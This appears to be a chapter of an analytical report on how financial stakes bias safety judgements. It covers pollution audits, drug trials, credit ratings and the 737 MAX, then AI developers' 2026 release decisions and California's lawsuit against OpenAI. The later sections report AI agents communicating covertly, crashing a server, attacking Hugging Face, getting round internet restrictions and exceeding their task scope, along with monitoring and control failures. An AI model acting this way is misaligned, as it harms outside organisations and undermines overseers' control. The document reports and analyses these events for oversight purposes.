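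Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants in the usual system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution under both systems. In the table, "just under the limit" means 75% to 100% of the legal maximum.

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of soot and dust just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
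| Repeat readings of soot and dust just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of soot and dust readings exceeded the limit, but 59% of repeat readings did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just under the limit.

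Duflo and colleagues could test whether the new system had simply attracted more honest auditors, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. The same firms reported more pollution at plants that had neither chosen nor paid them.

Plants in the new system also polluted less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the four economists' research network, reports a 28% reduction. A few exceptionally dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings cuts the estimate by almost half.

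The improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because honest reports changed the behaviour of plants that were likely to face severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

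The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. They had reasons to combine them. An auditor could take a higher fee without doing better work if nobody checked it. Checks alone would achieve little if a reputation for leniency still won the next contract, and random assignment wouldn't help if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring. Some separate evidence supports paying by accuracy, because reported pollution in the new system jumped when the bonus began. But the researchers did not randomise the bonus, so something else could have caused the jump.

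Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees across the state in 2015. J-PAL gives no results on whether the reports have stayed accurate since. Duflo and colleagues warn that the effects could weaken over time, for example if the people repeating the readings began to collude with the auditors.

The Gujarat trial is strong causal evidence that an assessor's financial position can change its findings, but AI developers differ from the auditors it studied. Those auditors were outsiders selling reports in a cut-price market, and many apparently invented their readings, which is bad faith and not just a conflict of interest. A developer's safety staff are insiders with salaries and often shares, and any bias could be much subtler. The plants also had no say over the legal limit, so the trial covers only bias in the estimate and leaves open whether a company with a stake would choose a lenient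 criterion.

### Drug trials funded by the manufacturer

Drug companies often pay for trials of their own products, much as AI developers test their own models. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways. Sponsored studies reported favourable effectiveness results 27% more often and reached favourable conclusions 34% more often. If 50 in 100 of the other studies reported favourable effectiveness results, about 64 in 100 sponsored studies would.

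Careless methods don't appear to explain the gap. Cochrane found no difference on most of the standard checks for bias, and sponsored studies did better on blinding, which keeps patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. Someone who checked each study for the usual flaws could therefore miss the problem. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists other ways the reviewers thought a sponsor could influence a study, including the choice of question, the analysis, the reporting of results and the "spin" in the conclusions. Sponsored studies' conclusions agreed with their own results less often than those of other studies.

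These figures are correlations. Companies might sponsor trials of the drugs they have most reason to believe in, so some of the favourable results could be true. The review also contains little evidence on safety. Only four papers compared how favourable the findings on harms were, and the plausible range ran from 36% fewer favourable findings in sponsored studies to almost three times as many. The review therefore could not establish whether sponsorship distorts evidence about harm, which is the evidence closest to a judgement about residual risk.

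*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) came much closer to a causal estimate by comparing trials that tested the same drugs against each other but had different sponsors. The drug company Wyeth, for example, funded 14 trials that compared its antidepressant Effexor with a rival's Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. It did better in only one of three trials with other funding. Across many antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer was involved in the trial than when the same drug was tested against the same competitors without that involvement.

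The estimate depends on trials of the same drugs being equally good tests, whoever paid for them. Oostrom checked this as far as the records allowed and found that doses, trial lengths and patients were similar. The comparison also showed that, as suspected, companies tended to test more effective drugs and chose weaker drugs to compare them with. Simple comparisons of sponsored and independent trials mix these effects together.

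Most of the 49% came from selective publication. Trials were more likely to be published if the sponsor's drug did well, and adding the unpublished trials removed much of the difference. The published record would have misled doctors even if every trial had been conducted honestly. An AI developer could produce the same effect by running ten tests and describing only the seven with reassuring results.

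Medical journals have a partial remedy. In 2005, leading journals began to refuse to publish trials that researchers had not registered in advance, so readers can now see when a registered trial's results are missing. Oostrom found that the sponsorship effect was smaller after that date, and smaller among registered trials than unregistered ones. Attitudes to openness also changed in the same period, so registration may not be the only cause.

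Drug testing is a close parallel to AI safety assessment because in both the company with the financial stake produces the evidence. But drug companies cannot approve their own drugs. They submit their trials to a public regulator, which normally wants several, and other researchers can repeat a trial after the drug is on sale. A 49% exaggeration of a drug's benefit also cannot be used to calculate the error in an estimate of catastrophic risk.

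### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies estimated how likely rare losses were, so their work is closer to estimating catastrophic risk than a chimney reading is. Before the financial crisis, banks packaged loans into investments called collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) and divided each one into slices. If borrowers stopped paying, the lowest slices took the losses first. The top slices could earn AAA, the safest rating. The bank that assembled a CDO paid the agency to rate it and could switch to another agency.

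Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). They compared the share of each CDO that a leading agency's own model would have rated AAA with the share the agency actually rated AAA. The agency often adjusted the model's result in the issuer's favour, and the likely explanations did not account for these adjustments. CDOs that had received larger adjustments were later downgraded more severely, so the adjustments don't seem to have reflected strengths that the model had missed.

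These figures come from an earlier draft by Griffin and Tang (2009) and may differ from those in the published version. On average, the agency rated 12 percentage points more of each package AAA than it would have under the model alone. For the fifth of packages that did worst on the model, adjustments raised the AAA share from about 43% to about 69%. Analysts adjusted upward 84% of the time, but their adjustments should have gone both ways if they had merely been correcting a crude model.

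The draft also reports that, among packages completed before April 2007, barely one in a hundred met the agency's published limit on the chance of default for an AAA rating, and more than nine in ten met only the limit for the next grade down. The agency therefore applied a more lenient limit than the one it had announced, in addition to making generous estimates. The same two faults let the firm in the worked example accept too much risk.

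This evidence is correlational, because nobody randomly assigned who paid the agencies. The agencies denied adjusting their ratings to please customers, and Griffin and Tang note that an official examination of more than two million emails found only a few embarrassing ones. But analysts could have distorted their ratings without ever deciding to please a client, by choosing the higher rating in each doubtful case.

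Duflo and colleagues cite research that better isolates the effect of payment. It compares two agencies' ratings of the same companies, where one agency was paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake.

Adding a second agency didn't solve the problem. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that AAA slices rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them. An agency also tended to adjust its rating upwards when its competitor used more lenient assumptions. If AI developers choose their assessors, adding more assessors to the market could make them more lenient.

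The agencies ran a formal model and then let people adjust the result. Developers reach their conclusions in a similar way, as OpenAI does when it assigns its risk tiers. This discretion can correct a bad test, but it also lets a financial interest influence the result. A simple check would be to record every case in which judgement overrides the scores and count how many of the changes favour release.

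### Boeing and the certification of the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some of an aircraft manufacturer's employees to do part of the checking of a new aircraft on the agency's behalf, while the manufacturer continues to pay them. This delegated certification is the closest of these arrangements to a developer assessing its own model, because the assessors work for the company that wants the approval.

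In March 2017, the FAA certified the first aircraft in Boeing's 737 MAX family. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020), the FAA amended an existing certificate because the MAX was the twelfth derivative of the 737. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight less than five months later, killing 346 people in all. Both crashes involved MCAS, flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down.

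A House committee investigated the Boeing 737 MAX for 18 months. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure, faulty technical assumptions, a culture of concealment and "conflicted representation" among the main factors in the committee's report. "Conflicted representation" refers to the divided loyalty of Boeing employees who acted for the regulator. People inside the company had worried about MCAS, but Boeing dealt with their concerns inadequately or dismissed them, according to the trade site AirInsight (2020). The committee also blamed "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" in its statement *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020).

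These findings describe how commercial pressure can influence a safety judgement, through deadlines and managers who don't want to hear about a problem. But they come from a single case, and the investigators knew the outcome. They couldn't compare this certification with one of the same aircraft without delegated staff, and divided loyalties may have been just as common on aircraft that never crashed. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report (WHYY, *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*), although its main facts aren't partisan.

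The causes also included both a wrong assumption about how pilots would react, which can be an honest error, and concealment, which is bad faith. Better incentives might have done little to prevent the wrong assumption. Aviation had a public limit on catastrophic failures throughout, so the 737 MAX shows that a strict criterion achieves little if the company's estimate is wrong and the regulator doesn't catch it.

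An AI developer has more freedom than Boeing had, because no regulator has to certify its model before release. If divided loyalties were a problem for Boeing employees who had a formal duty to the FAA, they could be a bigger problem for an AI developer's staff, who answer only to the company.

### Reasons to expect less distortion

Some people consider it settled that a financial stake distorts safety judgements. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) write in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that research shows financial auditors are systematically biased towards what managers want. Their example is Arthur Andersen, which overlooked signs of fraud while auditing the energy company Enron, a client that also paid it millions for consulting.

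Research on whether a financial stake distorts judgement is not uniform. Studies of the consulting fees auditors earn from the companies they audit have found no clear effect on audit quality. An auditor with a large consulting contract has more to lose by upsetting the client, so this finding counts against the simple view that auditors become more lenient with every extra dollar they are paid.

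These studies are weaker evidence that the conflict itself is harmless. An auditor without a consulting contract still depends on the client for the audit fee, so the studies compare more dependent auditors with less dependent ones. The Gujarat trial removed that dependence. It also had repeat readings to check who was right, whereas researchers usually have to infer the quality of a financial audit from indirect signs.

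Reputation can restrain an assessor too. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more. They expect reputation to work better where there are only a few large auditors, because each has more to lose, but they conclude from recent American history that it isn't enough without public oversight. Arthur Andersen's customers deserted it after Enron. Scholl argues that governments have since avoided closing large accounting firms for fear of leaving too few. An accounting firm that had audited FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, was fined only $745,000.

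For a manufacturer, the penalty for a disaster can be much larger. Boeing lost billions of dollars (Levin, 2020, *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*), and regulators grounded its best-selling aircraft. Like the owners of the firm in the worked example, Boeing's owners would have been far better off with an accurate estimate of the risk. The prospect of such losses didn't protect them, perhaps because managers were under pressure to meet a delivery date and the losses came later. Fear of liability may still have prevented other accidents, which would not appear in the record.

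There is also a good case for letting a company do much of the work. The engineers who designed an aircraft know it better than an official who sees the drawings for the first time. A regulator that delegates routine checks can draw on expertise it could not afford to hire and concentrate its own staff on the hardest questions. In drug research, much of the work would disappear without the companies. Oostrom cites estimates that industry pays for 70% of clinical trials and that a late-stage trial costs $35m on average. The better blinding in sponsored studies also suggests that industry funding brings some competence.

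Readers can allow for a known bias. Oostrom notes some evidence that doctors give less weight to industry-funded trials. The bias in a developer's risk report would do little harm if everyone discounted the report by the right amount, but to do that they would need to know how large the bias was. A developer that accepts its own residual risk also has to discount its own report, which is harder than discounting someone else's.

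The evidence as a whole makes it likely that a financial stake distorts technical judgements in some settings, by amounts large enough to matter. The distortion isn't inevitable, since the same Gujarat audit firms reported much more truthfully when their incentives changed. People who want to keep developers involved in assessing their own systems can also cite that result.

### Which remedies carry over to AI

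The table sets out the features that appear to have reduced bias, or made unbiased findings effective, and how far AI arrangements have them.

| Feature | Evidence that it works | AI arrangements by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone else assigns the assessor** | Randomised trial in Gujarat, as part of a package | Absent: developers choose their assessors |
| **A central pool pays a fixed fee** | The same package | No pool; METR takes no payment for risk assessments |
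| **Others repeat a sample of the assessor's work** | The same package | No routine checks of this kind |
| **Pay depends on accuracy** | Reported pollution rose when the bonus began, but not a randomised comparison | Absent |
| **Registration before the results are known** | A smaller sponsorship effect in drug trials | Partial: OpenAI sets some test scores in advance, but there is no public register |
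| **An authority acts on bad findings** | In Gujarat, the plants facing the harshest penalties cleaned up | The European Commission can act; most other authorities have weaker powers |

METR refuses payment, which removes one source of pressure more completely than a fixed fee would. But the Gujarat auditors also stopped depending on the plants for their next assignment, and METR will depend on developers for its next evaluation as long as they control access. Adopting one part of the Gujarat reforms won't necessarily bring a proportionate share of the 80% improvement.

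Koivula and Tlaie propose a scheme that comes closer to the full set of measures, funded by a pooled levy. Each developer would pay about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a levy of roughly $10m to $50m for each leading company in 2025 by their estimate. Assessors would rotate between companies after a set period and could report interference through a protected channel. The proposal has no direct equivalent of the repeat readings, so a careless or sympathetic assessor might go unnoticed.

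Gujarat also had plenty of auditors. In the first year of the trial, 42 firms were working in the two regions, and more firms wanted to join the new system than it had room for. AI may still have too few assessors in each speciality for a lottery to change much. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an assessor needs time to learn about a client, as it would with an AI developer, but these would leave even fewer assessors available at any moment.

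A more basic difficulty is that there is no agreed way to check whether an assessment of AI risk is correct. In Gujarat, a second engineer could return to the same chimney with the same equipment and show that the first reading was wrong. No equipment measures the chance that a model will contribute to a catastrophe. Two competent and honest assessors may disagree about that chance, and no one could tell which of them had earned a bonus for accuracy.

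Some parts of a risk assessment have right answers. A second team could repeat a random fifth of the attempts to get past a model's safeguards, or recount the answers to a staff survey such as Anthropic's. These checks could begin now and would catch invented or selectively reported results, but not an overconfident conclusion drawn from accurate ones.

The other industries eventually learned how wrong they had been, when borrowers defaulted, aircraft crashed, and researchers repeated the drug trials. A developer that underestimates a small chance of catastrophe may get no such correction for years, so any check on bias has to work before the harm occurs. Registration does this. A developer could publish its tests, and the scores that would count as dangerous, before seeing any results, and outsiders would then notice if it left out a test.

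## What AI release decisions have shown so far

Evidence of how people behave when they have a stake in a finding has begun to come from AI developers, as well as from polluting factories and drug trials. In several decisions in 2026, a company thought a model might be dangerous and stood to earn a lot of money from it. For each decision, outsiders can partly reconstruct what the company's assessment found, what its framework required, who decided, what money was at stake, and what the public learned and when. Most of the well-documented decisions are OpenAI's, so they are a poor guide to the rest of the industry.

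### GPT-5.3-Codex and the disputed safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High for cyber security, the lower of its two thresholds. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company had studied past cyber attacks that did severe harm and concluded that all of them required three skills: finding useful flaws, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. OpenAI had a test for each skill, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. On two of the tests it did little or no better than its predecessor, matching it on one and scoring 90% against 87% on the test of consistency.

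OpenAI didn't treat passing the tests as proof that the model was High, because a model could pass them and still fail against a well-defended target. But the company couldn't rule out that the model was High, so it followed the rule of applying stronger safeguards when in doubt.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires a model with High cyber capability to have protection against theft, safeguards against misuse before outsiders get the model, and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company. Misalignment safeguards protect against the model acting against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving staff or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety promises, claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards.

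*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the misalignment safeguards were necessary only when High cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction). OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in its tests, and that experts including the Safety Advisory Group had confirmed this. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the wording's meaning in the system card.

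The framework uses the phrase "in conjunction with" in the column that describes the risks, but the column that lists the required safeguards contains no such condition, which favours the Midas Project's reading. Someone could still argue for OpenAI's reading, because the risk column gives the reason for the safeguards and a rule might lapse when its reason doesn't apply. Several outside critics found the text clear, including Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode who later helped write the Not For Private Gain report.

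Even on OpenAI's reading, the company applied the burden of proof inconsistently. It treated the model as dangerous on cyber ability because it could not rule the danger out, but as safe on autonomy because the danger had not appeared in its tests. Yet it conceded that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute measures. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as about cyber ability, it would have needed the extra safeguards on either reading.

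According to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that its measures might not appear to meet the standard in its own framework. OpenAI resolved this doubt in favour of release and published its interpretation with the model. Nobody outside the company was responsible for deciding whether that interpretation was right before customers got the model.

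A breach of the framework could also violate California's transparency act. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation, and no public ruling on the dispute appears to have followed. OpenAI doesn't publish revenue by model, so the money involved in this release is unknown. For comparison, Gallagher reports that Anthropic's revenue was approaching a rate of $20bn a year in early 2026. At that rate, a company takes in $1m, the act's maximum penalty for one violation, in less than half an hour.

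A similar dispute may also be harder to raise in future. In May, OpenAI published the Governance Framework to satisfy this law. Not For Private Gain considers it weaker and notes that it omits the promise to stop development at the Critical level. If OpenAI broke a promise found only in its Preparedness Framework, it could argue that the law did not apply. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic had similarly created a separate compliance document, which Gallagher describes as a set of risk tiers with no binding safeguards.

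Google and xAI settled comparable questions in their own favour. Google promises to run new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. On 12 February it released a version of Gemini's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When asked about new evaluations, Google first said the older model's evaluations applied, then said it had run additional ones. A week after xAI set its 50% limit for dishonesty on the MASK test, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and said the limit didn't cover a model designed for coding.

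In each case, the developer decided what its own rule covered. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which looks for violations, so these examples are not a fair sample of release decisions. But they show that even a fairly precise rule leaves room for argument about which models, uses or conditions it covers.

### The restriction on Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, two months after dropping its pledge to pause, Anthropic decided not to put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It instead gave access to selected organisations, which could use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers found them. Anthropic stated in the model's system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction.

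The decision probably cost Anthropic money, though nobody outside the company knows how much. If general sales would have raised annual revenue of $20bn by a tenth (an invented figure), the company gave up about $170m in revenue for each month of the restriction. But a company that calls its model too powerful to sell gets a lot of attention, and organisations that try the model early may become large customers. A restricted release also uses less computing capacity, which is expensive and often scarce.

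None of this shows that Anthropic's stated reason was false, since a decision can be sincere and also good for business. But Anthropic chose the restriction, wrote its terms and picked the organisations, and it could have lifted the restriction just as freely.

### Testing and training around the Hugging Face attack

Before the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI was deciding whether to keep running evaluations, not whether to release a model. Not For Private Gain reconstructs these decisions, mostly from the company's own reports. In May, some OpenAI staff noticed that AI agents working on separate tasks were communicating with each other, but did not understand the significance. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to a cyber security evaluation and advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". On 4 July, agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed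 its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and the attack came within days. The monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of trouble were not running on these evaluations.

OpenAI chose to let the evaluations continue on 27 June and again on 7 July, and nobody outside the company knew there was a decision to make. The staff did not know how events would end. Warnings that come to nothing are common in any large computer system, and the June advice may have looked reasonable. But if nobody estimated the risk of letting the evaluations continue, OpenAI took that risk without accepting it in ISO's sense.

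The frameworks are weakest at this stage because most of their sign-off procedures start when a model is being prepared for release to customers. Not For Private Gain notes that the Governance Framework largely applies to models deployed outside the company. The safeguards at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute were meant for internal use. The Preparedness Framework justifies them by warning that a model able to get past monitoring could undermine OpenAI's control of every other risk. The attack shows that this danger was real, but it doesn't establish who interpreted the rule on these safeguards correctly in February.

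Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible and called the attack a "warning shot". On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had slowed its training while it introduced new safeguards. According to Axios, it paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation. OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August.

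OpenAI's pause was costly, since expensive computers and staff had to wait or do other work while competitors carried on, but it was short. OpenAI does not appear to have published its conditions for restarting before it paused, so outsiders could read about the new safeguards but could not check whether the restart met conditions set in advance. The restart did not end the problem. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes another pause in late September, after an agent in a training run got round a restriction on its internet access.

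OpenAI said the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee would oversee the investigation of the attack, but has not disclosed whether anyone consulted the committee about the restart. The committee's chair described two formal delays when he testified in court on 12 May, so both happened before the restart.

### GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level

OpenAI's framework reserves the Critical level for abilities that create a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". In cyber security, for example, a model would reach this level if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

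OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, designated the model as Critical on 1 September, and began releasing it as GPT-6 Astra two days later. Of those 27 days, only the last two were of much use to outsiders who wanted to examine the safeguards before the first customers got the model.

Whether OpenAI obeyed its own rule also depends on how one reads it. Not For Private Gain says that the company paused some training and evaluation in August, whereas the framework refers to halting further development. The same critics complain that OpenAI improvised Astra's safeguards when it needed them instead of following an existing standard. OpenAI can answer that the framework required it to specify the safeguards before continuing, and that it did. It restarted its largest run four days before the announcement, but it may have settled the safeguards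 internally by then, and it is not clear that the run was related to Astra. Still, a company that writes a standard while preparing to release a particular model can easily fit the standard to that model, even unintentionally.

OpenAI gave Astra's most powerful cyber functions only to a small group of testers, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026). The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. The remaining risk therefore depends on how well those refusals and the access limits hold. OpenAI accepted that risk without stating a probability, and the public could not tell how close the decision was.

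OpenAI also makes a general argument for releasing powerful models widely. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Sam Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that the future is safer if power is "broadly distributed", because more people can then help society withstand AI disasters. They compare this to how better roads, seat belts and traffic laws made driving safer without stopping people from driving. However, car makers did not write the traffic laws, whereas here the developer itself is deciding what is safe. The argument has some force for cyber security, where defenders can use the same model to repair their systems. But it also implies that the profitable choice is the safe one, so a developer has reason to distrust its own judgment of the argument.

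### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Later in September, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's reason, according to ITPro, was that the new agent did not stay within the scope of its tasks. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the finding came from OpenAI's internal tests.

The best evidence in OpenAI's favour is that it found the fault itself and gave up the launch. It had a finished or nearly finished product and a planned date, no law required approval, and rivals were releasing new models every few weeks.

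The decision cost OpenAI less than it first appears, because GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale and the company lost only the extra revenue that a better version would have earned. An agent that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, since a business that asks it to tidy one database doesn't want it to alter three others. After the summer's incidents, another one could have driven away customers and led to regulation. Not For Private Gain cites reports that OpenAI was planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and another scandal would have lowered the share price. OpenAI does not appear to have said which rule in its framework, if any, the model failed, so it is hard to know whether the company would make the same decision about a similar model if there had been no recent incidents.

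### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the business and the OpenAI Foundation, whose safety committee is supposed to restrain the business. It alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. No court has ruled on these allegations.

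The complaint focuses on testing. It accuses OpenAI of deliberately leaving out or removing protections while experimenting with models, despite having assured the public that it worked under strict control. It also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped their test environment, failed to follow its own policies, and had a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. A developer that profits from releasing its systems is open to that last accusation, but proving it would take evidence of why people at OpenAI made their decisions, because the events of June and July would look much the same if the staff had simply misjudged a warning.

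According to the complaint, OpenAI recently told California Attorney General Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are the company's own reports, not confirmed attacks. It is hard to judge how serious a typical case was without knowing what OpenAI counts as losing control. The complaint also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages. In August, a coalition of 15 states had also demanded greater openness from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

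OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he called the company's response to the attack extensive and transparent and said it would keep working with the attorney general. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he also cited the published technical and independent reports and stronger safeguards. He is right that OpenAI is not alone, since models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, although Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious. Regulators have reason to investigate those rivals too, but the rivals' failures are only a partial defence for OpenAI.

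The state relies on its Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance law, which apply to all businesses. The title page does not cite the transparency act. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The state might count violations differently, for example by treating each misleading statement as one.

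The demand that OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct could matter far more. In the worked example, taking away half the firm's gain would lower its break-even risk from 2% to 1%. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models would go further, because a judge would then help decide what counts as adequate protection. Either remedy would come after the alleged misconduct, possibly years later.

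California also benefits financially from AI companies. The Los Angeles Times reports that they attracted $366bn in venture capital to the state in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. This gives the state a reason to be lenient, but it still sued OpenAI. Attorney General Bonta is also an elected politician, however, with something to gain from confronting an unpopular company. There appeared to be no further filing and no formal answer from OpenAI in court by 22 November, when Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reported his latest comments.

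### The decisions side by side

No developer has published the revenue at stake in any of these decisions, so the table describes it in words.

| Decision in 2026 | What the assessment said | What the framework required | Who decided | Money at stake | What the public learned, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Release of GPT-5.3-Codex** (February) | High cyber ability possible; no long-range autonomy seen | Misuse safeguards; misalignment safeguards in dispute | OpenAI's leadership, advised by its safety group | A new coding product | OpenAI's reading of the rule, on release |
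| **Restriction of Claude Mythos Preview** (April) | Unusually strong cyber ability | No restriction, according to Anthropic | Anthropic | General sales of its strongest model | The restriction and the reason, with the announcement |
| **Continued cyber tests at OpenAI** (June and July) | Suspicious activity traced to a test | Misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use, with the same dispute | Staff handling the incident; role of senior people unclear | Delay to development | Nothing until after the attack |
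| **Pause and restart of training at OpenAI** (August) | Containment and monitoring had failed | A halt if a model might be Critical, until safeguards were specified | OpenAI; the safety committee's role is unclear | Weeks of delay | The pause on 18 August; the restart within days |
| **Release of GPT-6 Astra** (September) | Critical cyber ability | A halt until safeguards were specified | OpenAI; the safety committee's role is unclear | A new flagship product | The safeguards, two days before release |
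| **Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra** (September) | The agent did not stay within its tasks | No specific rule cited | OpenAI | Extra revenue from a better version | The decision and a brief reason, in late September |

### Weighing the decisions

The developers of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra each held back a model that customers wanted and that they could legally have sold. These decisions count against the view that companies always put profit first, and they make it more plausible that people inside the companies can stop a launch.

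These refusals are weaker evidence that the companies apply the right criterion, because even the purely selfish firm in the worked example turns down releases that are too risky for itself. A refusal is evidence about the criterion only if the danger fell mainly on other people. An agent that goes beyond its task threatens the developer's own customers, so a selfish firm might well have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra too. The decision on Mythos Preview is better evidence, because many of the people attackers could have harmed with it would never have been Anthropic's customers.

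The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute and the events of the summer are reasons not to rely on the developer's word. In February, OpenAI interpreted its own rule, and nobody with authority reviewed the interpretation before release. In July, the public first heard about the attack from the victim. OpenAI's delay in recognising the attack suggests poor monitoring more than concealment, but in either case the public needs a source of information other than the company.

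An independent decision-maker might not have done better. A regulator that approved releases could have read the framework as OpenAI did and approved GPT-5.3-Codex. It might have delayed Astra for months, or allowed its release sooner so that defenders could use it. If its powers began only when a developer wanted to sell a model, it could not have stopped the June evaluations. To have had a chance of stopping them, it would have needed authority over testing and staff who recognised the warning. OpenAI's own staff did not recognise it, though they were much closer to the system.

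Nobody can rerun these decisions with a different decision-maker, and most of what is known about them comes from the companies. Their system cards report the tests they chose to run, and their accounts of incidents rely on their own investigations. METR and Redwood could check part of OpenAI's account of the July attack, but outsiders have no comparable account of how Anthropic decided to restrict Mythos Preview or how OpenAI weighed the risks of Astra.

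Refusals are also easier to publicise than quiet approvals. In an invented example, a company might face ten doubtful decisions in a year, refuse twice and go ahead eight times. If it announces both refusals and outsiders learn of only one doubtful approval, it appears to have refused in two cases out of three, when it refused in one out of five. The bias can also run the other way, because watchdogs and journalists look for broken promises and have little reason to report a cautious decision that nobody noticed. Counting the known cases on each side is therefore a poor way to estimate how often a developer puts safety ahead of revenue.
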